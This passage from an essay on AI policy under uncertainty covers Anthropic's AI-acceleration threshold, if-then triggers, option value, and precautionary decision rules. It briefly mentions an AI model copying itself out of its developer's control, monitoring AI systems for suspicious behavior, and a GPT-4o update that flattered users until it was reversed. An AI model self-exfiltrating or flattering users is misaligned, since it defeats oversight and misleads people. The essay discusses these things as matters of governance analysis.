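The observed acceleration was also very close to the threshold of a factor of two. In August Anthropic had put it below two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its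 models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rule that counted only observed progress would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is surely smaller than the error in the estimate.

Acting on expectations reduces the delay, but it makes the plan depend on a forecast again. The forecast is at least modest, since it covers the pace of AI capabilities at one company, which simple trends have predicted fairly well, and not AI's effects on society. But outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, and the filing does not identify the models or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration.

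The response is also much less dramatic than the threshold, and passing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to record critical development work, have AI search for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders will review. But Zinner notes that the policy's more demanding steps are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

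### Where triggers fail

Signposts help only with developments that planners thought to monitor. Mengesha finds that the leading laboratories' safety policies have triggers for particular hazards but none for several mixed cases, such as an AI model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or gradual psychological harm to vulnerable people who talk to AI for long periods. Haasnoot and colleagues allow a trigger to start a general reassessment when a plan's basic assumptions have failed, but someone still has to notice the failure.

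Measuring results instead of causes, as Smith's profit tax does, helps with part of this problem. But the income scheme would not respond to an AI system that interfered with elections, and no payment rule would help after a catastrophe that killed most of the people it was meant to support.

Delay is harder to remove, because quick signals tend to be noisy. If the income scheme required six months of falling employment before it paid more, it would seldom react to a false alarm, but people who had lost their jobs would wait half a year for help. Mengesha warns that false alarms reduce trust and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed signals let harm build up. Collecting the data also costs money, and he argues that without steady funding, monitoring becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) likewise says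 that adaptive governance requires up-to-date information, and adds that a system's behavior can change abruptly.

Governments and companies may also ignore a trigger when its conditions are met. In 1997 the US Congress passed a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. Congress let one cut take effect, in 2002, then overrode the formula every year until repealing it in 2015. By contrast, Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. This is probably because doctors stood to lose money and could organize against a cut, while few politicians want to cancel a raise for pensioners. An income scheme is therefore likely to pay out as promised, though it may be hard to shrink again if employment recovers. A rule that makes AI companies stop a profitable project is much more likely to be overridden, as the Medicare formula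 was.

Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans before a crisis. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would work only if it were large compared with the profit from going ahead. Companies also have reason to stay out of the registry, since vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

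Even an arbitrary threshold can be useful if everyone knows it. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate change, in which people had to contribute to a common fund to prevent a disaster. When they were unsure how much was needed, they contributed far less, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Similarly, governments might all be willing to restrict a dangerous kind of AI, but each might hold back because it doesn't know when the others will act.

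### From comprehensive to contingent plans

Premise 2 is false as a general claim. A government needs a good forecast to write a law that sets taxes and job guarantees for every stage of automation. For the income scheme, it needs only a harm that people can describe and measure, and a response that would help if that harm occurred. It has all of these even under Knightian uncertainty. Hayek's objection is also much weaker against the scheme, because the scheme uses one aggregate statistic and lets people decide how to spend the money or what work to look for.

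The objection applies again as contingent plans become more ambitious. Suppose a government tracks five measures, such as youth employment and labor's share of income, and divides each into three levels. That gives 243 combinations, and a plan with a different response to each would require nearly as much knowledge as the comprehensive plan it replaced. Contingent plans work best when they are few and simple and each addresses a separate problem, which makes them similar to the piecemeal reform that Lindblom and Karl Popper favored.

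Contingent plans are also closer to Cochrane's position than his opposition to the economists' statement suggests. He would have one if he said how far hiring must fall before he would stop waiting, and which measure he would then support. His doubts about regulators would still be a reason to prefer cash payments to job protection, but they would not justify putting off the choice until hiring falls.

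## Waiting, learning and irreversible choices

Cochrane wants governments to wait before they regulate AI, while supporters of a pause want companies to wait before they build or deploy it. Both hope to learn something in the meantime and fear that acting too soon would do lasting damage. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such reasons justify waiting. The answer depends heavily on whether people can undo a choice and on how they find out that it was a mistake.

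### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea of option value in 1974, in an article on environmental preservation. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed it with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A government that builds the road loses the old forest for good, but one that keeps the forest can still build later. Keeping the forest therefore has extra value if the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out this option value because it replaces each uncertain benefit with its average. As a result, Henry argued, governments make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

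Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies deploy a new kind of AI system. Deployment brings a benefit of 10 now. Later it brings either another 10, with probability 0.9, or a loss of 120, with probability 0.1. The expected value is 10 + 9 − 12 = 7, so by this simple calculation the government should allow deployment.

But suppose research will soon reveal whether the system is safe, even if nobody uses it. A government that waits gives up the first 10. It then allows deployment only if the system is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so waiting is better.

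If people can learn the answer only by using the system, the government will know no more after waiting than it does now. Deploying later would be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so it would never go ahead, and waiting is therefore worth 0. Deploying now is better, and better still if companies can withdraw the system before it does harm, because they keep the first 10 and avoid the loss. A small trial that earns 2, reveals the answer and is easy to stop would be worth 2 + 9 = 11.

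| Situation | Deploy now | Wait | Small trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the answer; deployment is permanent | 7 | 9 | not available |
| Only use reveals the answer; deployment is permanent | 7 | 0 | not available |
| Only use reveals the answer; companies can withdraw in time | 19 | 0 | not available |
| A small trial reveals the answer; full deployment is permanent | 7 | 0 | 11 |

The chance of harm is 10% in every row, so the amount of uncertainty cannot explain why the best choice changes between rows. Within a row, however, a different chance of harm could change the best choice. In the first row, deploying would be better if the chance were below about 8%, and in the second, waiting would be better if it were above about 15%.

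Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *D* is the later payoff from deployment, and refusing deployment pays nothing, then

option value = E[max(*D*, 0)] − max(E[*D*], 0)

where E means the expected value. In the first term the government chooses after learning *D*, and in the second it chooses beforehand. In the example the first term is 9 and the second is 0, so the option value is 9. It can never be negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

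A positive option value does not mean that waiting is best. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused the two. In the example, waiting has an option value of 9 but is worth only 2 more than deployment. If the first benefit were 13 instead of 10, deployment would be worth 10 and the government should go ahead, even though it could not reverse the decision and would learn more later.

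The research also has to be reliable, because if it misses a real danger, the government may approve a harmful system after waiting. With the original numbers, waiting is better only if the research would catch a real danger at least 83% of the time. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the related point that delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. A pause is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that the effects of AI are unknowable.

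Few studies have measured option value. The OECD chapter describes one of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Option value may also matter less than such questions for AI, where people disagree enormously about the size of the harms and benefits.

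### When better science later means less caution now

In the forest example, the government either builds the road or doesn't and cares only about average outcomes, so the more it expects to learn, the more careful it should be now. This rule can fail when people choose how much of a harmful product to use and also dislike risk. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) gives the exact condition under which it holds.

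In their model, people consume a useful but possibly toxic product in two periods, and the damage comes in the second. The damage equals *x*(*kc*₁ + *c*₂), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the amounts consumed, *k* is the share of the first amount that stays harmful and *x* is the unknown toxicity. Scientists learn something about *x* before people choose *c*₂. The question is whether the prospect of better research leads people to consume less in the first period.

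Better research has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. People will be able to match their later consumption to the real danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to consume less now. But their later consumption will also vary more, because they will consume a lot if the news is good and little if it is bad. Prudent people respond by consuming less now, much as they save more when their income is unsteady.

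The balance depends on the utility function *v*, which gives the well-being that people get from second-period consumption. Risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier, Jullien and Treich proved that better research reliably reduces early consumption only if

*P* ≥ 2*A*

at every level of consumption. This is also enough to guarantee the result if the damage has only two possible levels, if the risk is small, or if risk tolerance (1/*A*) changes in a straight line with consumption. In other cases, the result can go either way.

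For the most common utility function, *A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c*, where *γ* is relative risk aversion. The condition then becomes *γ* ≤ 1, and at exactly 1 better research has no effect. The same *γ* appears in the interest-rate formula, where economists often set it at about 2. At that value, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now. But Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the theory does not settle whether a real government should consume more or less now.

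They then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove what they have already released. This gives people another reason to hold back, and if *P* ≥ 2*A* it adds to the precautionary effect. In a simulation with *γ* = 0.5, better research cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With *γ* = 2 the effects conflicted, and a little more learning reduced early consumption in some cases and raised it in others. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that irreversibility favors caution in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

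The model fits AI harms that build up with total use, as the loss of a skill might when people rely on AI to do their work. It fits a single catastrophe less well. Regulation can also be hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's observation that a society which invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot quickly get its money back. When Kolstad included this in a model, early precaution was no longer the best policy.

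### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied option value to AI. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology will be unable to give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be one such sector, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it is clear that they harm learning.

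Society learns simply by waiting. If the technology has a flaw, the disaster has a fixed chance of arriving each year, whether or not anyone uses it. Each year without a disaster therefore makes a flaw less likely. The harm from a disaster grows with the technology's power, and in the main version of the model it is always large enough that people would want to go back to the old technology.

A government should let a sector adopt once this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In the simplest case, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

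*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*h* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the output of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *G* and *g*, and *ρ* is the discount rate. *μ* is the current probability that there is a flaw, *λ* is the yearly chance of the disaster if the flaw exists, *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *h* is the harm as a multiple of the sector's output. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output lost forever, and the second is the amount by which future harm exceeds future output.

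In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, which gives a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that traps the sector. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. In the safest sectors, where harm only cancels output, a government should allow the new technology in the first year only if it is at least 25% better than the old one. The whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

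A better technology can spread more slowly. By the formula, the safest sectors adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors wait longer because the harm in a trapped sector grows with the technology forever. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly harm that starts at 1 and grows at 2.6% has a present value of about 71, compared with 500 if it grows at 3.8%.

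The long delays depend heavily on these assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by waiting in the first years. The model also assumes that nobody ever repairs a trapped sector or finds a way to limit the harm, although a society with centuries to work on the problem probably would. Acemoglu and Lensman present the numbers as a simple example and say that the true values are hugely uncertain. Their qualitative result is more durable: if people can learn about an irreversible danger by waiting, it makes sense to start with the safest uses.

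Private firms would not follow this path, because they bear only part of the harm. A sector-specific tax could correct their incentives, but a single tax on all sectors could not change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so a dangerous use that is profitable and mainly harms other people, such as spreading disinformation on social media, might still come early. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-harm sectors choose freely whether to adopt and bars the others until a set date. Regulators would need to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous. Hayek would doubt that they could, but Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk and treats critical infrastructure and law enforcement, for example, as high-risk.

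### If only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn just by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". In his model they learn by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so people learn nothing if no one adopts it.

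Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that AI is harmful is *p*, and people count each unit of second-period value as *β* units today. If they can reverse adoption, adopting fully at once is worth

*b* − *pd* + *β*(1 − *p*)*b*

because they will continue only if AI turns out to be safe. Take *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and *β* = 0.9. Without any learning, adoption pays only if *p* is below 33%. With learning, it pays up to 49%. A government that put the chance of harm at 40% would expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second, so it should go ahead even though it is pessimistic.

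Irreversibility makes partial adoption attractive. With the same numbers, a government that puts the chance of harm at 30% would allow full adoption if it could never learn anything. If it can learn from use, its best choice is to allow adoption in about 59% of the economy and wait for the result. At 35%, it would allow no adoption without learning, but would allow about 46% with it. Gans summarizes the effect of learning on early adoption in a table, where an optimist is someone who thinks adoption would be beneficial on average without learning.

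| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| From time alone | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The dispute over whether people can learn by waiting predates the debate about AI. In a 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "independent" learning, which happens whether or not anyone develops a piece of land, from "dependent" learning, which requires development. Biologists can test whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down, but an oil company off the California coast has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm, and that even dependent learning may take only a little development, such as an exploratory well.

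AI can cause both kinds of harm. Before a model is released to customers, testers can check whether it can break into computer systems. By contrast, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A laboratory cannot easily reproduce how millions of students and teachers will adjust to a chatbot. Gans's argument is strong for these harms, provided someone measures them.

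The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. In the model, the first harm is a signal that society survives to act on. If the first clear evidence that a system is uncontrollable is the loss of control, people learn of the danger too late to benefit from knowing. The model also assumes that harm shows up within one period, but some harms take decades to notice.

For such dangers, the effect of a pause depends on which activity it stops. A pause on deployment still lets researchers study a finished system under security controls. A pause on training leaves them with weaker systems, which may not behave like the one they are worried about, so they may learn less during the pause. But if the danger begins as soon as the system exists, training it in order to study it already exposes people to that danger.

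### Speed limits and pilots

People often learn about a technology both by using it and by watching what happens over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down later. The company is less cautious than the regulator, either because it escapes some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains, and it may also know more about the dangers.

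They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. For example, a regulator might allow 1 million users this year and 10 million next year, but keep the lower cap if problems appear. Whatever the company privately knows, society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the scale directly using its own information. The company may go slower than the cap. Because it is less cautious than society, anything that worries it enough to slow down would worry society too, so its restraint can only help.

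This partly answers the knowledge problem, because the regulator does not have to learn what the company knows. But the regulator still needs its own estimates of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly evidence will come in, and it may not be able to make them under radical uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. That result applies to a regulator who wants what is best for society, so it does not rule out the kind of lobbying that led the US Congress to override its own formula for doctors' pay.

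Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems now seems premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained counts in favor of learning from use. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the worked example deployment turns out well nine times in ten even when waiting was the better choice. Acemoglu signed the letter, but it had little effect. Gans wrote in Business & Finance that there had been no discernible pause.

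Companies that buy AI face a smaller version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. A firm that deploys now builds its systems around today's models, so it gets only part of the benefit when better ones appear. For example, if capability rises from 100 to 200 and the firm can use half of the improvement, it ends up at 150. A firm that waits can start with the better model but has learned nothing about using AI in its own business. With a pilot, the firm learns what it needs to know at a limited cost and can still make the larger decision later, as with the small trial in the worked example.

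### Which AI harms people can undo

Every harm is irreversible in the sense that nobody can change the past. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, therefore finds irreversibility poorly defined and separates two meanings. A choice may be irreversible because it closes off options, which is the meaning behind option value, or because it destroys something that money cannot replace, such as a species. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses. A bad investment in a data center is irreversible only in the first, since the owner cannot get the money back but can earn more.

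Whether a company can withdraw an AI system depends partly on how it released it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company reversed the change within days. It could do so because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot withdraw the model, because anyone can copy the file and neither the developer nor a government will be able to remove every copy.

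Users can also make a system hard to withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many people who had grown attached to it complained, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. A hospital or tax office that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work would have a more practical reason to object. A system that was easy to remove in its first month might become very hard to remove within five years.

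Job losses are partly reversible. A government can replace lost income fairly quickly, but it cannot give a 30-year-old the early training that employers stopped offering eight years earlier. If AI is one reason firms hire fewer young people into exposed occupations, a later recovery in hiring may do little for those who missed out.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this pattern as a general problem. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but people do not know enough about its effects to see what to change. By the time the effects are clear, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that studied the motor car in the early 1900s and considered dust from untarred roads its worst problem.

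The story supports both sides of the dispute over AI. Cochrane can point out that the commission could not have written sensible rules about suburbs, smog or carbon dioxide. A supporter of precaution can reply that, by the time people understood those problems, they had built whole cities around the car.

In the worked example, the dilemma arises when only use reveals the danger and full deployment is permanent. The two ways out are to learn earlier, through small trials, or to make later correction easier. Collingridge preferred the second. He doubted that better forecasting would help, and advised decision-makers to favor technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct.

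For AI, this might mean a hospital keeping enough trained staff to work without its AI system, or an agency writing contracts that let it change suppliers. Neither step requires a forecast of what will go wrong. Gaining one kind of flexibility can still reduce another. Publishing a model's weights frees customers from depending on a single company, but nobody can then recall the model.

### Whether governments undo their rules

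A restriction can also become permanent, which makes the option to lift it later worth little. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 in 2020, so agencies add more than they remove. But Congress has abolished some regulators after decades. The Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887 to regulate railroads, lasted until 1995, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, lasted from the late 1930s until 1985.

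However, the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and found that governments often restructured or ended them. A program's chances of survival depended strongly on whether the party that created it was still in power. Their study covered programs in general rather than safety rules, but politics affects rules in a similar way. A 1996 law gave Congress a fast way to cancel recent regulations. Congress used it successfully only once in the first 20 years, then more than a dozen times in 2017, after control of the White House changed.

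Governments have reversed some early AI rules quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These cases show that restrictions on AI are not always permanent. The second also shows that an election can end a rule even when nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

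Biology provides the best example of a pause that worked as option value suggests it should. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed the next year that most of the work could resume under safeguards, and the US government relaxed its own guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence of safety built up. The pause was short and covered specific experiments, and researchers could study the danger in contained laboratories. Few companies had money at stake, which made the pause much easier to agree on than one in AI would be now.

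Other restrictions have prevented people from gathering the evidence that might have ended them. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of noise. The ban covered quiet and loud aircraft alike, so manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter ones. No president ordered regulators to repeal it until 2025. Lifting a restriction also may not restore what it prevented. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and began again in 2004, but European farmers still grow very few of them. The freeze was not the only cause, since public opinion was also hostile. Economists have also used option value to defend this kind of delay. The OECD chapter cites work by Justus Wesseler suggesting that postponing the crops' introduction had a positive value.

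In the worked example, the risk that a temporary ban becomes permanent can change which choice is better. When research will reveal the answer, waiting is worth 9 and deployment 7. If there is a chance *s* that the ban becomes permanent even when the system proves safe, waiting is worth only 9 × (1 − *s*), and deployment is better once *s* is above 22%. If there is instead a chance *w* that companies could withdraw the system before it did harm, deployment is worth 7 + 12*w* and is better than waiting once *w* is above 17%. Someone who trusts governments to lift bans but doubts that companies would withdraw products will therefore favor waiting, and someone with the opposite view will favor deployment, even if they agree completely about AI.

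These thresholds depend on the size of the loss. If the possible loss were 1,200 instead of 120, deployment would have an expected value of −101, and waiting would be better even if the ban were certain to become permanent. Companies would need about a 92% chance of withdrawing in time for deployment to match the temporary ban's expected value of 9. Fear of permanent regulation is therefore a serious objection to pausing AI to prevent moderate harms, but a poor one when the harm would be catastrophic and its probability is anywhere near 10%.

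An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely, but the ban may then end before the research does. In the original example, a government that waits, learns nothing and has to allow deployment anyway ends up with −3. It has given up the first 10 and still runs the full risk, so it would have done better to allow deployment at the start. A fixed-length pause is worthwhile only if the research is likely to finish in time, or if the government can extend the pause if the research takes longer.

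## Rules for choosing when probabilities are missing

Nobody can calculate an option value without estimating how likely harm is. A government under Knightian uncertainty has no sound estimate, but it still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so, and different rules can lead to opposite policies on the same facts.

### Four rules

Suppose a government can let AI companies go ahead, make them go slowly or restrict them. It lists three possible states of the world. AI may be benign, AI may be catastrophic, or restraint may prove costly, perhaps because a pandemic arrives that advanced AI would have stopped. The government can give each policy *a* a score *u*(*a*, *s*) in each state *s*, but it cannot say how likely the states are. It could use any of these rules:

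- **Equal weighting:** treat all *n* states as equally likely and choose the policy with the highest average score, (1/*n*) Σ *u*(*a*, *s*).
- **Maximin:** find each policy's worst score and choose the policy whose worst score is highest, maxₐ minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*).
- **Minimax regret:** choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, minₐ maxₛ [*B*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)], where *B*(*s*) is the best score that any policy gets in state *s*.
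- **Maxmin expected utility:** take a set *C* of plausible probability distributions, find each policy's lowest expected score across the set, and choose the policy for which it is highest, maxₐ min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*).

The first three need no probabilities from the government:

| Policy | AI is benign | AI is catastrophic | Restraint proves costly | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
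|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −100 | 50 | 16.7 | −100 | 80 |
| Go slowly | 60 | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 | 50 |
| Restrict | 0 | −20 | −80 | −33.3 | −80 | 130 |

Equal weighting favors going ahead, while maximin and minimax regret both favor going slowly. If the government deletes the third state, the worst score for restriction improves from −80 to −20, and maximin favors restriction instead. Equal weighting then gives a tie between going ahead and going slowly. No list of disasters is complete under radical uncertainty, and a lobbyist could therefore change the policy by persuading officials to add or drop a disaster, without offering any evidence about how likely it is.

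Equal weighting has a further weakness, which is that its result depends on how finely people divide the possibilities, as in the dispute over counting scenarios. If the government listed three kinds of catastrophe instead of one, all with the same scores, the rule would favor going slowly, and with four it would favor restriction.

Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who followed it would refuse a much better job in another city if getting there meant flying, because the plane might crash.

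The best option under minimax regret can change when an option that nobody would choose becomes unavailable. If restriction turns out to be impossible because other countries won't cooperate, the largest regret from going ahead falls to 40, while the largest regret from going slowly stays at 50. The government should now go ahead under this rule, although neither policy has changed.

Maxmin expected utility comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They relaxed Savage's rules to allow for a dislike of unknown odds, and proved that anyone who follows the relaxed rules acts as if using maxmin expected utility, as the cautious bettor facing Ellsberg's urn does. With only the first two states in the table, every policy does worse as catastrophe becomes more likely, so only the top of the government's probability range matters. The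 government should go ahead if the top is below 50%, go slowly if it is between 50% and 60%, and restrict if it is above 60%.

Those thresholds are high because, in the table, the harm of a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of a benign outcome. If the catastrophe scores were 100 times as large, a government whose range of estimates reached only 3% would choose restriction. Maxmin expected utility is the most useful of the four rules because it uses whatever people do know about the odds. But someone has to decide which estimates are plausible enough to include, and one extreme estimate can determine the choice.

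### The precautionary principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This is easy to accept because the measures still have to be worth their cost. A strong version forbids a new technology until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

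*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a strong version of the principle, but only for risks of ruin, meaning total, irreversible harm that can spread everywhere, such as human extinction. Under this version, anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, the paper recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

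Part of their case is that small risks of ruin accumulate. A society that takes 10,000 risks of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of ruin, even though each risk may look reasonable on its own. This holds as long as the risks don't shrink. If the first generation of advanced AI carried a 1% risk and each later generation carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2%.

They also argue that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss that no benefit can outweigh. But the same reasoning applies to restricting AI, which might also lead to ruin, for instance by leaving people defenseless against an engineered pandemic. Both policies would then have an infinite expected loss, and the government could choose between them only by comparing how likely each is to cause ruin, which requires the probabilities it lacks.

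In the same paper, Taleb and colleagues make a better argument, that people who distrust climate models should want more caution rather than less. Someone who doubts a forecast should expect a wider range of outcomes, both good and bad. Where ruin is possible, the extra good outcomes cannot make up for the extra bad ones, because nobody recovers from ruin. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that research on climate damage a century ahead was very poor, citing it as an example of how badly economists understand the distant future. If Taleb and colleagues are right, poor forecasts are no reason to worry less about extinction. Their argument is weak when applied to jobs and wages, because governments can repair at least some of that damage.

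The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, since precautions create risks too. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is proven safe may let patients die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The principle would forbid releasing an AI model that might help terrorists, and also withholding one that might discover a new antibiotic.

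In his 2020 article *Maximin*, Sunstein calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but accepts that it may make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities and the worst case is very bad. It is harder to justify when avoiding the worst case is expensive or gives up very large gains. Sunstein warns that maximin ignores the "miracles" a technology may offer, meaning small or unknown chances of an enormous benefit. Requiring companies to test whether their models can break into computer systems is easy to defend with maximin, because it costs little. A permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder to defend, since it would give up any miracles too.

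### Nuclear power and modified crops

Cochrane gives both technologies as examples of caution that did harm. He told the Cato Institute that the world has a climate problem and expensive electricity because it lost nuclear power for a generation.

There is good evidence that caution about nuclear power has led to deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed much of its nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and their pollution killed people. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices in Japan rose after the reactors there stopped, so people used less heating. They estimated that the resulting deaths from cold outnumbered those from the accident.

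Cochrane's larger claim is exaggerated. Electricity and heat plants produce only about 40% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, so nuclear power alone could not have solved the climate problem. American orders for reactors had also collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Safety rules were only one reason for the rising costs. France built most of its reactors under a government program that began in 1974, and they came to supply about 70% of its electricity. This counts against Cochrane's suggestion that few governments have steered a technology successfully.

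The lost benefits are easier to see with crops. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies in 2014 and found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. Cochrane also mentions rice enriched with vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024. Caution caused only part of the delay, because the first version, published in 2000, contained too little of the nutrient and scientists needed several years to improve it.

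Taleb and colleagues would leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because the harm from an accident is limited and well studied. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the genes can spread to wild plants and nobody can recall them. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues could reply that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But if no amount of safe experience can count, the precautionary principle becomes a permanent ban, because a proposer can never meet the burden of proof.

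Cochrane's examples are also selective. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the safety data were inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused. Caution worked out well because delaying a sedative for a year or two did little harm, whereas closing a working reactor does a great deal. A pause in AI might do little harm or a lot, depending on its length and on what the AI would have done.

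### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst cases could dominate a cost-benefit analysis of climate change. His result depends on "fat tails", probabilities that fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

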